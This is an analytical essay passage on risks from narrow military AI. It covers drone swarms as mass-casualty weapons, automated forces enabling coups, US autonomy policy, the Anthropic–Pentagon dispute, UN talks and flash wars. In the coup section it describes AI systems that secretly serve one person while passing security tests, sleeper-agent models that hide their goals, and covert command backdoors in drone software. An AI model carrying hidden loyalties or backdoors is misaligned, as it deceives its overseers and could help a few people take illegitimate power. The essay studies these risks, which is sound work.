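Choussat's July 2026 argument is about threats to cities, not to the whole species. He says armies still use human pilots because software on a battlefield has to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, ignore decoys, and find the weak points of an armoured vehicle. An attacker who wants to kill civilians at random doesn't need to do any of this. Choussat cites a remark by Ukraine's Azov brigade that attackers indifferent to civilian deaths can send a drone at anything that moves.

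Choussat writes that drones able to find people inside buildings already exist, though they typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. He expects simpler, disposable ones to cost thousands within a few years, if they don't already. He thinks the components are available and only need to be combined, and that ethics and the lack of a military use hold such weapons back more than engineering does.

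The contrast between the two tasks is convincing, and it matters for the wider argument about narrow AI because, contrary to a common assumption, more dangerous machines don't always need more intelligence. A drone that can't recognise a child or a surrendering soldier is adequate for a massacre, even though it is useless to an army that wants to obey the laws of war.

Choussat may still underestimate the work of combining the parts. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to get from demonstrations to regular service. Car companies have to worry about every pedestrian their cars might hit, while someone attacking civilians can accept far more mistakes about whom the drones hit, which makes recognition easier. But the attacker still has to keep the drones from crashing, getting lost or running out of power on the way, and indifference to the victims doesn't make that any easier.

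Choussat expects cheap swarms of thousands or even millions of killer drones to be available everywhere eventually, but he does not give a specific date. He says being ready for them matters much more than whether this takes 5, 10 or 15 years.

Readers challenged Choussat when he posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*. Several pointed out that anyone who wants to kill civilians at random already has simpler and cheaper ways to do it, while armies nearly always want to kill some people and spare others. Choussat replied that drones could threaten many more people than the same quantity of ordinary munitions, which might appeal to a weak state that wants to deter a stronger one. On this view, the main worry is a state that deliberately builds an arsenal, and the terrorists in the film matter less.

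### Defences, logistics and retaliation

Kallenborn lists many ways to stop small drones, including nets, machine guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming and other drones. Bard College's Drone Center counted 537 anti-drone systems on the market. Scharre argued that chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. Choussat replies that each defence has gaps, especially in a city. Jamming does little to a drone that needs no radio link, interceptors can cost far more than the drones they shoot down, and nets protect only the places they already cover. Ukraine has covered miles of road with nets, but it knows roughly where the front is, and a country at peace is unlikely to cover every street.

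Choussat's figure of 75% partly reflects how well defences work when both sides expect drones every day. An unprepared city would probably stop fewer on the first day. After that its residents would stay indoors and improvise, and soldiers would arrive with better equipment. But Choussat fears that people trapped indoors would run out of food and medical help, and that more would die in the following weeks than in the attack itself. That seems possible where no army can come to help, as in a besieged city, but much less likely in a country with working emergency services.

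Actual attacks provide only a little evidence. In January 2018, home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Kallenborn counts 13 drones and Turchin 31, so one of them may have reversed the digits. Russia said it stopped them all and nobody was hurt. The group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. He also cites a computer model in which eight drones attacked an American destroyer and about four hit it, though available jamming equipment could reduce that number significantly. One of Choussat's critics claims, without giving a source, that only one of the thousands of long-range drones fired at Israel in the past year succeeded. Long-range drones are also larger and easier to track than small ones. All these cases involve military targets or large drones, so they can't show how a city would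 fare against small autonomous ones.

Logistics are a bigger obstacle than money, at least for a state. If a quarter of the drones arrive and each kills one person, an attacker needs 40,000 drones to kill 10,000 people. Under its 2025 plan, Ukraine would buy that many in just over three days. But Ukraine spreads its drones along a long front, where thousands of crews charge, prepare and launch them every day. To send 40,000 against one city at once, an attacker would have to prepare and launch them together without anyone noticing the preparations. Ukraine needed about a year and a half to prepare its 117-drone attack on Russian bomber bases.

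Terrorists face the same problem with fewer people and less money. If an autonomous drone costs $5,000, in line with Choussat's estimate of "thousands", 40,000 would cost $200 million. One reader adds that the software would need repeated testing, and that terrorist groups have few skilled engineers and many intelligence agencies watching them. Choussat agrees that terrorists won't build such weapons first, but expects them to obtain drones from armies that mass-produce them, much as the Houthis in Yemen came to use Shahed drones. This is a good reason to worry about terrorists having these drones ten years after the first army builds a large stock, but not about terrorists building their own.

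Retaliation should deter many of the attackers who could overcome these obstacles. A government with factories and a large drone force also has cities to lose, and Choussat's critics argue that armed groups that hold territory have something to lose too. Small, scattered cells could survive retaliation, as Choussat replies, but they are also the least able to assemble 40,000 drones.

Nine years after the film's release, nobody is known to have carried out an attack like the one it shows. Only three years after the release, a comment on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued that such drones were probably not so easy to build or so useful, since nobody seemed to be developing them publicly. That argument has weakened, because Russia has reportedly used the V2U, a drone that selects its own targets. The lack of an attack is better evidence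 about motives than about technology. Governments at war have found more use for drones that extend the reach of their other weapons. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar use in Sudan's civil war, where the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, used drones to strike Port Sudan, about a thousand kilometres from any territory they held. The drones spread the devastation over a larger area but didn't replace traditional weapons.

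### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

The American government alone has used 20 different definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so Kallenborn asks what sets nuclear, biological and chemical weapons apart from other weapons. He considers the amount of harm they do, their inability to spare civilians, and their unusual ways of killing, such as disease, poison and radiation. Drones that carry conventional weapons don't meet the last of these criteria.

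Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold of harm because its owner can keep adding drones. But an army can also keep adding artillery, which is not considered a weapon of mass destruction. His case therefore depends mostly on swarms' inability to spare civilians. He expects software to remain unable, in the near term, to tell reliably whether someone is carrying a rifle or a rake, or whether an armed man is a soldier or a farmer. He concludes that armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction if they move and choose targets entirely by themselves, but that swarms in general are not.

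If drone swarms were classed as weapons of mass destruction, the treaties that forbid such weapons on the seabed and in orbit would apply to them. Voters may also respond to the label. In a 2012 poll, 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63% said they would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

Under Kallenborn's definition, however, a swarm might stop being a weapon of mass destruction if engineers improved its ability to recognise people, even though it could kill just as many. A government could use the same improvement to pick out an ethnic minority, and Kallenborn warns that such swarms might attract governments bent on genocide. So the definition helps decide which treaties apply, but it is a poor guide to how many people a swarm could kill.

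Kallenborn and Choussat disagree about whether drone swarms would make good deterrents. Kallenborn expects swarms to be very effective against civilians and infantry but poor at deterring states, because a deterrent must be reliable and there are many ways to stop a drone. Choussat thinks weak states would value them because, unlike a disease, a swarm could devastate one city without spreading back to its owner. For now Kallenborn has the better argument. An enemy has little reason to fear a weapon that has never worked at full scale, and its owner can't easily prove that it works without using it to kill large numbers of people.

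### Cities, countries and the world

Choussat attributes 80% of the casualties in the war in Ukraine to drone strikes, which probably means that drones have killed tens of thousands of people. But human pilots steered most of those drones, and the deaths occurred over years. Autonomy would let an attacker kill faster and with fewer personnel.

A state that prepared for long enough could probably use autonomous drones to kill thousands of people in an unprepared city, now or within a few years. Matching the death toll at Hiroshima would take at least 360,000 drones if a quarter of them got through. That is about as many as Ukraine planned to buy each month in 2025, all sent to one place. A state could afford such an attack but would find it very hard to organise, and any state able to do it probably has bombs or missiles that could kill as many people more easily. Even an attack on that scale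 would not be transformational unless it started a larger war.

To kill a large part of a country's population, a foreign attacker would have to strike repeatedly, while people learned what to expect and the country's army and allies fought back. A government that turned drones on its own people would not face these obstacles, because it would already control the territory and its victims would have no air defences. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide needed more than a hundred thousand people to take part. Autonomous weapons might let a government kill on the same scale with a few thousand technicians, without having to persuade anyone else to join in. This is the most plausible way for drone swarms alone to cause harm on a transformational scale.

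There are still far too few armed drones to kill everyone in the world. Nobody makes anything close to 10 billion of them, a working one costs about fifty times Turchin's target price, and no government has an obvious reason to want everyone dead. If a world war broke out, drones could make it deadlier, particularly for people whom other weapons had missed.

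## Whether automated forces let a few people take and keep power

A government that wants to massacre its own citizens needs other people's help, and so does a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election. Soldiers have to fire, police have to make arrests, and officials have to draw up lists of targets. Any of them can refuse, stall, leak the plan or change sides. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They had tanks in the streets, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

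### Machines that only have to obey

Automated weapons could remove this obstacle, and the reasoning is short:

1. A ruler's power depends on many people who carry out orders.
2. Because they can refuse, the ruler has to pay, persuade or frighten them, and some orders are too risky to give.
3. A machine that does one of their jobs obeys whoever controls it.
4. Each job that passes to machines therefore leaves fewer people who can refuse.

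Ngo's worry about totalitarianism relies on the same mechanism. A drone that fires at whatever its operator marks would be enough, and it doesn't have to want power or know what a government is.

Consciousness might make a machine less useful to a tyrant. Soldiers who refuse to shoot at crowds do so partly because they feel pity or shame, or fear prosecution. A machine that feels nothing has none of these reasons to disobey. But a machine that had feelings and always obeyed would serve the tyrant just as well, so its usefulness depends on whether it can refuse orders.

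Even a small chance of refusal could stop an order that many people must carry out. Suppose an order to fire on protesters needs the cooperation of 50 unit commanders, and each has a 95% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If one commander with the same chance of obeying can send the order to every weapon by software, the chance is 95%.

This argument exaggerates the protection that human soldiers give. A ruler seldom needs every unit, and commanders watch one another, so they tend to obey or refuse together. A ruler can also replace people who refuse. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general in charge of China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and the army went in without him. Refusal has stopped some coups and massacres but not others, and an automated force would remove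 the possibility of refusal.

### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out how a small group or even one person might use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors:

- *Loyalty to one leader.* Armies and governments replace people with AI systems that obey a single person or a small group.
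- *Hidden loyalties.* Somebody builds AI systems that appear to follow the law and pass security tests but secretly serve that person.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy.

Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the areas that matter for seizing power, including public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. It states that all three factors depend on AI much more advanced than existed in 2025. Such systems would be general or very close to it, so the arguments support a claim about narrow weapons only if they still hold without that assumption.

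In Forethought's military scenario, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders, including orders that could help him stage a coup.

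A drone that follows an image on a screen can't tell whether its orders are lawful, so nobody can train it to refuse to take part in a coup. In this respect narrow weapons are worse than more general systems, which could at least in principle recognise a coup. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and then test whether the models follow them. This safeguard doesn't work for narrow weapons, because they can't understand such rules.

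However, narrow weapons replace only the people who shoot, so a ruler who has only armed drones still needs nearly everyone else to keep working. Soldiers and police also search houses, guard prisoners, calm crowds and notice when someone has bribed a guard. Officials collect taxes and run hospitals. In Forethought's scenario, AI can take over all of this work, so strikes and civil disobedience lose their force and the ruler can discard even close allies.

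But a ruler may not need workers' consent. Occupying armies and slave owners have made people work under threat, though making the threat believable used to take many armed men. If drones could do this cheaply, a ruler could leave the economy in human hands and need the goodwill only of those who keep the drones running. Forced workers are slow, and they steal and break things, so the country would probably be poor, but it could still be stable. Automating force alone might therefore make a ruler less dependent on other people than the many jobs machines can't do would suggest.

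**Hidden loyalties.** Forethought describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company replaces his staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation does the same to the next, until secretly loyal systems are running military robots. This could happen without any other human knowing. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their real goals until they see a chance to act on them.

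A narrow weapon could have a cruder version of the same flaw. A programmer could make drones accept commands from a second, secret source, or stop them from firing at any vehicle that transmits a certain signal. Testers who didn't know the signal could watch the drones fly for months without seeing anything wrong. Plotters could then disable or take over the part of the army loyal to the government whenever they chose. A single supplier might be enough if its software ran a whole fleet, as one company's software may for the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets.

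People would have to put a hidden loyalty into a narrow system and keep quiet about it, and it wouldn't spread into new designs by itself. Independent engineers who read the code would also have some chance of finding it. Hidden loyalties therefore don't require general intelligence, except for the kind that no human knows about, which depends on AI that can do AI research.

**Exclusive access** depends on general intelligence more than the other factors do. A private advantage in strategy, persuasion and weapons research at once would require a very broad system. A plotter with narrow AI might have exclusive control of some weapons but would have no special insight into how to use them.

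A coup may not require many automated weapons. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has between several hundred and a thousand soldiers, so a few thousand armed machines near the capital might be enough. But much of a coup consists of convincing everyone else that it is already over. Drones can kill a minister, but someone still has to call the generals in the provinces and persuade them by bargaining or bluffing. Human plotters can do that, and machines would mainly reduce the number of soldiers who had to join the plot.

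The type of AI matters more after the coup. Forethought thinks coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by leaving AI systems to pursue the leaders' goals far into the future. Drones can't do this, because someone has to inherit command of them and the generals may disagree about who. But a dictatorship can outlive its founder without AI, as in North Korea, which the Kim family has ruled since 1948. Narrow AI weapons pose a transformational risk if they make such regimes easier to create or harder to remove.

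### Amodei's warning about "fingers on the button"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, writes that autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need humans to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane humans are willing to be. He pictures millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. His main fear about such weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed, so one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today's *'Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army'* (2026) reports that he repeated the warning that March and said that human soldiers, by contrast, work within a framework of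 discipline and ethics.

Amodei, too, is writing about very capable AI. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. In his scenario, powerful AI controls the drones locally, and an even more powerful system coordinates them worldwide. He adds in a note that most of the weapons used in Ukraine at the time were not fully autonomous.

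Only one of the two claims in his warning depends on powerful AI. Building an army that nobody on Earth could defeat would require enormous advances in design, manufacturing and strategy, but an army that needs few operators could be built without them. Such an army might lose badly to a foreign power and still be strong enough to control unarmed citizens, which matters more to a ruler who mainly wants to stay in office.

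Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, but he also worries about democracies. The United States has legal safeguards against using its forces on its own people, such as the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for police work. He thinks governments could get around such safeguards because AI tools take so few people to operate. He also considers AI companies, including his own, a possible threat, but ranks them lower because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

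Amodei wants democracies to have AI weapons so that they can resist autocracies, but he also wants strict limits on them, perhaps with oversight from branches of government other than the executive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, rated these remedies above the warnings. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of stoking fear to win regulations that would hurt its competitors, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made a similar charge. Amodei rejects the accusation. Even if it were fair, it would be a reason to check his claims rather than dismiss them, and the claim about operators is easy to check.

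### How many people a drone army needs

Take the army of 10 million drones, and suppose that each operator can direct 200, the number in the Chinese television demonstration. Then:

10,000,000 ÷ 200 = 50,000 operators

This is generous, because nobody has shown that one soldier can direct 200 drones in combat. The table gives the number of operators for other ratios and for a smaller force of 200,000 drones that a ruler might keep around the capital.

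| Drones per operator | Operators for 200,000 drones | Operators for 10 million drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 10 million |
| 200 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

Staffing three shifts a day raises the number of operators from 50,000 to 150,000. If one technician can charge, repair and reload 100 drones, the army needs another 100,000 people, for a total of 250,000, not counting those who make batteries or drive trucks. For comparison, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of some 16 million.

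Recharging would also limit how many people 10 million drones could watch. If a small drone flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour, only a third of them are in the air at any moment, enough to follow about 3.3 million people. Money is less of an obstacle. Ukraine planned to pay about $580 per drone in 2025, and at that price 10 million would cost $5.8 billion, although reusable drones would cost more.

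So Amodei's single leader would still need plenty of help, but 50,000 operators are easier to select for loyalty than a million soldiers. A ruler who needs a million soldiers has to take more or less ordinary people, with relatives among the protesters. If he needs only 50,000 people in a country of 100 million, he can choose the most loyal person out of every 2,000, pay them very well and house them away from everybody else.

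However, each operator would have more power. A drone operator who changed sides might take 200 armed machines with him, while an infantryman takes only his rifle. Rome's Praetorian Guard, a small and well-paid force meant to protect the emperor, killed several emperors. A careful ruler would therefore want software that let headquarters overrule any operator, but the people who maintain that software could then turn against him instead.

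The number of operators also depends on how precise the ruler needs to be. An order to shoot anyone outdoors after a curfew is simple enough for narrow software to follow, and one person could in theory send it to every drone at once. Breaking up a protest without provoking a revolt is much harder, because it requires judging each street as events unfold, which takes either many operators or AI with a broad understanding of people. A regime with few supporters and only narrow weapons would therefore tend to use crude repression, which sometimes brings more people out against a government.

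### Technicians, rivals and cheap drones

As long as people repair and supply the drones, the power to refuse passes from soldiers to technicians and factory workers. There are fewer of them, and a strike at a drone factory doesn't stop the drones already built, so it may take effect too late to save protesters. But unlike a soldier who refuses to fire, one engineer with access to the update server could ground an entire fleet, and might be able to pass it off as a mistake.

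Many countries also depend on foreign parts. Even Russia's V2U drone reportedly relies on Chinese and American electronics. A supplier could in principle cut off a regime that turned such weapons on its people, though those parts reached Russia despite sanctions. All of these checks would weaken if robots could do repair and factory work, but that would require machines much more versatile than drones.

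Rival forces are another obstacle. Rulers who fear coups often split their forces into an army, a presidential guard and several kinds of police, each of which can block the others. They could split their drones in the same way. Forethought recommends that democratic governments do something similar by buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Dividing control works well against an ambitious general or a dishonest supplier, but less well against a president whom all the forces obey, unless some of the people who pass on his orders can refuse.

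The United States is centralising some of its work on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* says the command will build and provide such systems for the whole military. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still only a proposal, under a plan due to lead to it by October 2027. The president can create it himself but has to notify Congress, the Senate has to confirm the commander, and special budget powers may need a new law. For now a small planning office coordinates the work while the army, navy and air force keep most of the money. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous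 Warfare Command* that an internal memo gave the project near-term deadlines two months after Hegseth's announcement.

Armies have had central commands for centuries, but those commands have relied on thousands of people to pass on and carry out their orders. The danger of a coup would come from removing those people, not from central command itself. A command that buys drones for the whole military could remove these people, or it could design systems that require several officers to approve an attack.

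Cheap drones also help weaker forces fight stronger ones. Ukraine had far fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, so it turned to inexpensive drones, which account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times. DroneXL (2026) reports that CJNG, a Mexican drug cartel, also uses drones and AI tools. In Myanmar, groups resisting the army that seized power in 2021 attacked it with converted commercial drones, and the army then bought large numbers of its own.

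Amodei answers this objection by arguing that only a side with comparably powerful AI could match its enemy's drones, and that the leader might pull further ahead as each generation of AI designed the next. This is a serious point about powerful AI, but it doesn't apply to narrow weapons. A quadcopter with image-matching software can't design its successor, and its parts are for sale. If AI stays narrow, no government is likely to keep a large lead in drones for long.

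Cheap drones make it harder to conquer a country or wipe out an armed rebellion, but they help unarmed protesters very little. Ukraine has factories, an army and rich allies, and the groups in Myanmar hold territory. A crowd in a capital city has none of these, and the government can restrict drone sales, jam the signals and arrest anyone seen with a controller.

Narrow weapons therefore seem more useful for keeping power than for taking it. Someone who already rules can buy them openly, choose the operators and pay the technicians. An outsider has to do all of this in secret or steal the machines from the state. The most plausible danger is a leader who refuses to leave office in a country where the security forces might once have forced him out. On the assumptions above, he would still need about 250,000 cooperative people for a force of 10 million drones, or about 5,000 for a force of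 200,000. He would also need a population too frightened or divided to stop working. General intelligence would make this easier but isn't required. Since the buyer would be a government, much depends on the rules that governments accept for themselves.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. According to Army Recognition, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before deployment, unless the weapon is exempt.

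When the 2023 version of the directive came out, Breaking Defense quoted the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, who said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also sets no minimum number of people who have to agree before a large force attacks, so a president and one loyal officer could in theory supply the human judgement for a million drones. Because the directive is a department policy rather than a law, a defense secretary can change it without asking Congress.

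On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

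The question is hard partly because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing definitions without replacing them. CSIS argues for a wider definition that includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if an ordinary drone carries out the attack. The wider definition is more useful for understanding who holds power, because a few people could control an army through that software while each weapon still seemed to be directed by a human.

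*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has already deployed. Commanders have reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. But it also removes one more group of people who could refuse to help a few people take or keep power.

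### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum followed a dispute over that kind of refusal. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a later court filing that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

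Anthropic said current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that AI could assemble scattered data into a profile of anyone's life. Her Campus' *Automized Killings* quotes Amodei as saying that the military should make military decisions and that his company objected only to these two broad areas of use. Hegseth replied that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. ČT24's *Firma Anthropic uspěla u soudu ve sporu s Pentagonem* reports that the government also told the courts the restrictions left commanders uncertain and could cause technology to shut down during an operation.

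On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The company challenged both designations, and the courts have so far split:

- *California.* Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation provisionally in March and ruled it unlawful in August. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports her finding that the government had retaliated against a critic. The law in question focuses on adversaries who might sabotage military systems.
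- *Washington, D.C.* On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation, with one of three judges dissenting (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This law is broader. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that it covers anyone able to deny or disrupt the use of a technology, so Anthropic didn't need to have bad intentions.

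In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request.

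Whatever the courts decide, a company's refusal looks like a weak check on the state. Like the general in 1989, a supplier that refuses can be hard to replace, but a determined government can usually find another. In May 2026, while the case was going on, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks (ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*). The military also did not stop using Claude at once. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that the military was still using it in March to support the bombing of Iran.

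Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was also narrower than its chief executive's warning, since the company objected that they were unreliable, while he warned that too few people could control them. The first argument loses its force once the weapons work well, but the second gets stronger, because a usurper would want a drone army that obeys perfectly. Claude is also a broad language model, and a firm that makes simple guidance software for drones might never face the question of whom its product is used against. The same program works equally well against an invading tank and a protester's car.

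### The UN talks

The general rules of war already apply to autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), so an attacker using them has to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. But no treaty sets specific prohibitions on these weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

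The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, and seven, including Brazil and Austria, had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

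Instead, a group of government experts has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. Human Rights Watch also criticised the delay, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. The critics have reason to be impatient, because the same consensus rule will apply in 2028 and the countries that objected are among those that would give up the most under a treaty.

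Even a binding protocol might do little to stop a ruler from turning drones on his own people. A 2001 amendment extended the convention from wars between states to civil wars, but not to riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A new protocol with the same scope would limit an army's use of drones against a foreign enemy or a rebel force. A government that used them against protesters would instead have to answer to human rights law and its own courts, if it still obeyed them.

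## Whether military AI makes war between nuclear powers more likely

Warheads would cause the deaths in a nuclear war, so AI would matter by changing how likely such a war is. Even a small change in that likelihood would be important because the harm would be so large. Maas and colleagues report that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. They also cite estimates that smoke from a much smaller exchange of about 100 bombs could cut harvests enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation, though other scientists dispute the climate models behind those estimates.

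### Swarms compared with warheads

Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within several years. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons alone could cause one in the near future.

They argue that a government that already has nuclear missiles would gain little from building a swarm of small killer drones, because the swarm would cost nearly as much as a missile. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has suggested that such drones could cost $100 each. If half of them succeed and delivery doubles the price, causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. They also doubt that factories could make enough drones, and cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade.

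That forecast was far too low. Killing a million people would take two million drones at Aguirre's success rate, fewer than Ukraine alone planned to buy in 2025. But launching so many drones within range of their victims would still be difficult, so the conclusion holds up better than the argument about factories. Maas and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as swarms that spread chemical or biological agents or swarms that a government uses for genocide.

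They think AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through its effects on nuclear forces, and describe six ways this could happen:

- *Automated launch decisions.* Software could authorise a launch, or choose the targets after a launch order, without human supervision.
- *Pressure on human decisions.* AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to think. Leaders might also rush because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the enemy's AI is very fast.
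- *Failures in supporting systems.* Nuclear forces depend on power grids, computer networks and vehicles. AI that runs these could fail and disrupt the forces indirectly.
- *False information.* Convincing fakes could mislead leaders in a crisis. A third country might plant them to provoke a war between two others.
- *Cyberattacks.* AI could help attackers break into military networks. Some networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so the victim might take an attack on one of them for the start of a nuclear strike.
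- *Threats to retaliation.* AI could help one country find the weapons that another relies on to strike back.

Maas and colleagues call these scenarios hypothetical and don't estimate how likely any of them is. They find little serious interest among governments in automating launch decisions, but late in the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. If operators switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the country's missiles more or less automatically, with only a few people involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Perimeter didn't need general intelligence, or even modern AI. It may have made Soviet leaders less hasty, since they could wait for proof of an attack and still expect retaliation if they were killed.

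### Flash wars

The 2010 flash crash is the usual analogy for a war started by machines reacting to one another. On the afternoon of the crash, an American investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day, and more than half of that fall had taken only a few minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and buyers returned.

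No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Paul Scharre and others use the term "flash war" for a military version. Suppose two countries' uncrewed aircraft patrol the same strait:

1. One aircraft turns sharply to avoid a collision.
2. Software on the other side classifies the turn as the start of an attack and jams the aircraft's radio.
3. The first side's software has instructions to treat jamming as hostile, so it fires.
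4. Other aircraft join in, and ships and shore batteries receive automatic orders to defend them.

Each machine has followed its rules, but the two countries are now fighting, and neither government decided to.

The rules of retaliation determine whether a clash grows, and the speed of the responses determines whether anyone can stop it. Suppose the two sides together respond once a second, and each response uses 1.2 times as much force as the last. After 20 seconds, the force has grown 38-fold. If each response instead uses 0.8 times as much force as the last, the force falls to about 1% of its original level in the same time. In either case, if an officer needs five minutes to understand what is happening, 300 responses will have occurred before the officer can intervene.

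Physical weapons would slow this escalation because missiles run out and aircraft take minutes to cover long distances. Jamming and cyberattacks could escalate roughly as fast as the stock market moves, but a naval battle probably couldn't. Navies have also used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades without starting a war, though these guns fire in the last seconds of an attack and don't usually face the enemy's automatic guns.

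The comparison with the stock market is too optimistic in one respect. Stock exchanges could halt trading and later cancelled many of the worst trades, but no authority has the power to make two hostile navies stop fighting, and deaths cannot be reversed. Rivals could agree in advance on similar safeguards, such as a hotline and a rule that their machines withdraw after a first exchange of fire, but each would have to trust the other to comply.

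The comparison with a stock market crash is too pessimistic in another respect. The trading programs that started a crash could carry it all the way down, but drones fighting each other can't launch a nuclear missile unless somebody has connected the two systems. A flash war would more likely leave two governments in a battle they hadn't chosen, with very little time to end it, and people would decide whether it went further.

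### Submarines and mobile missiles

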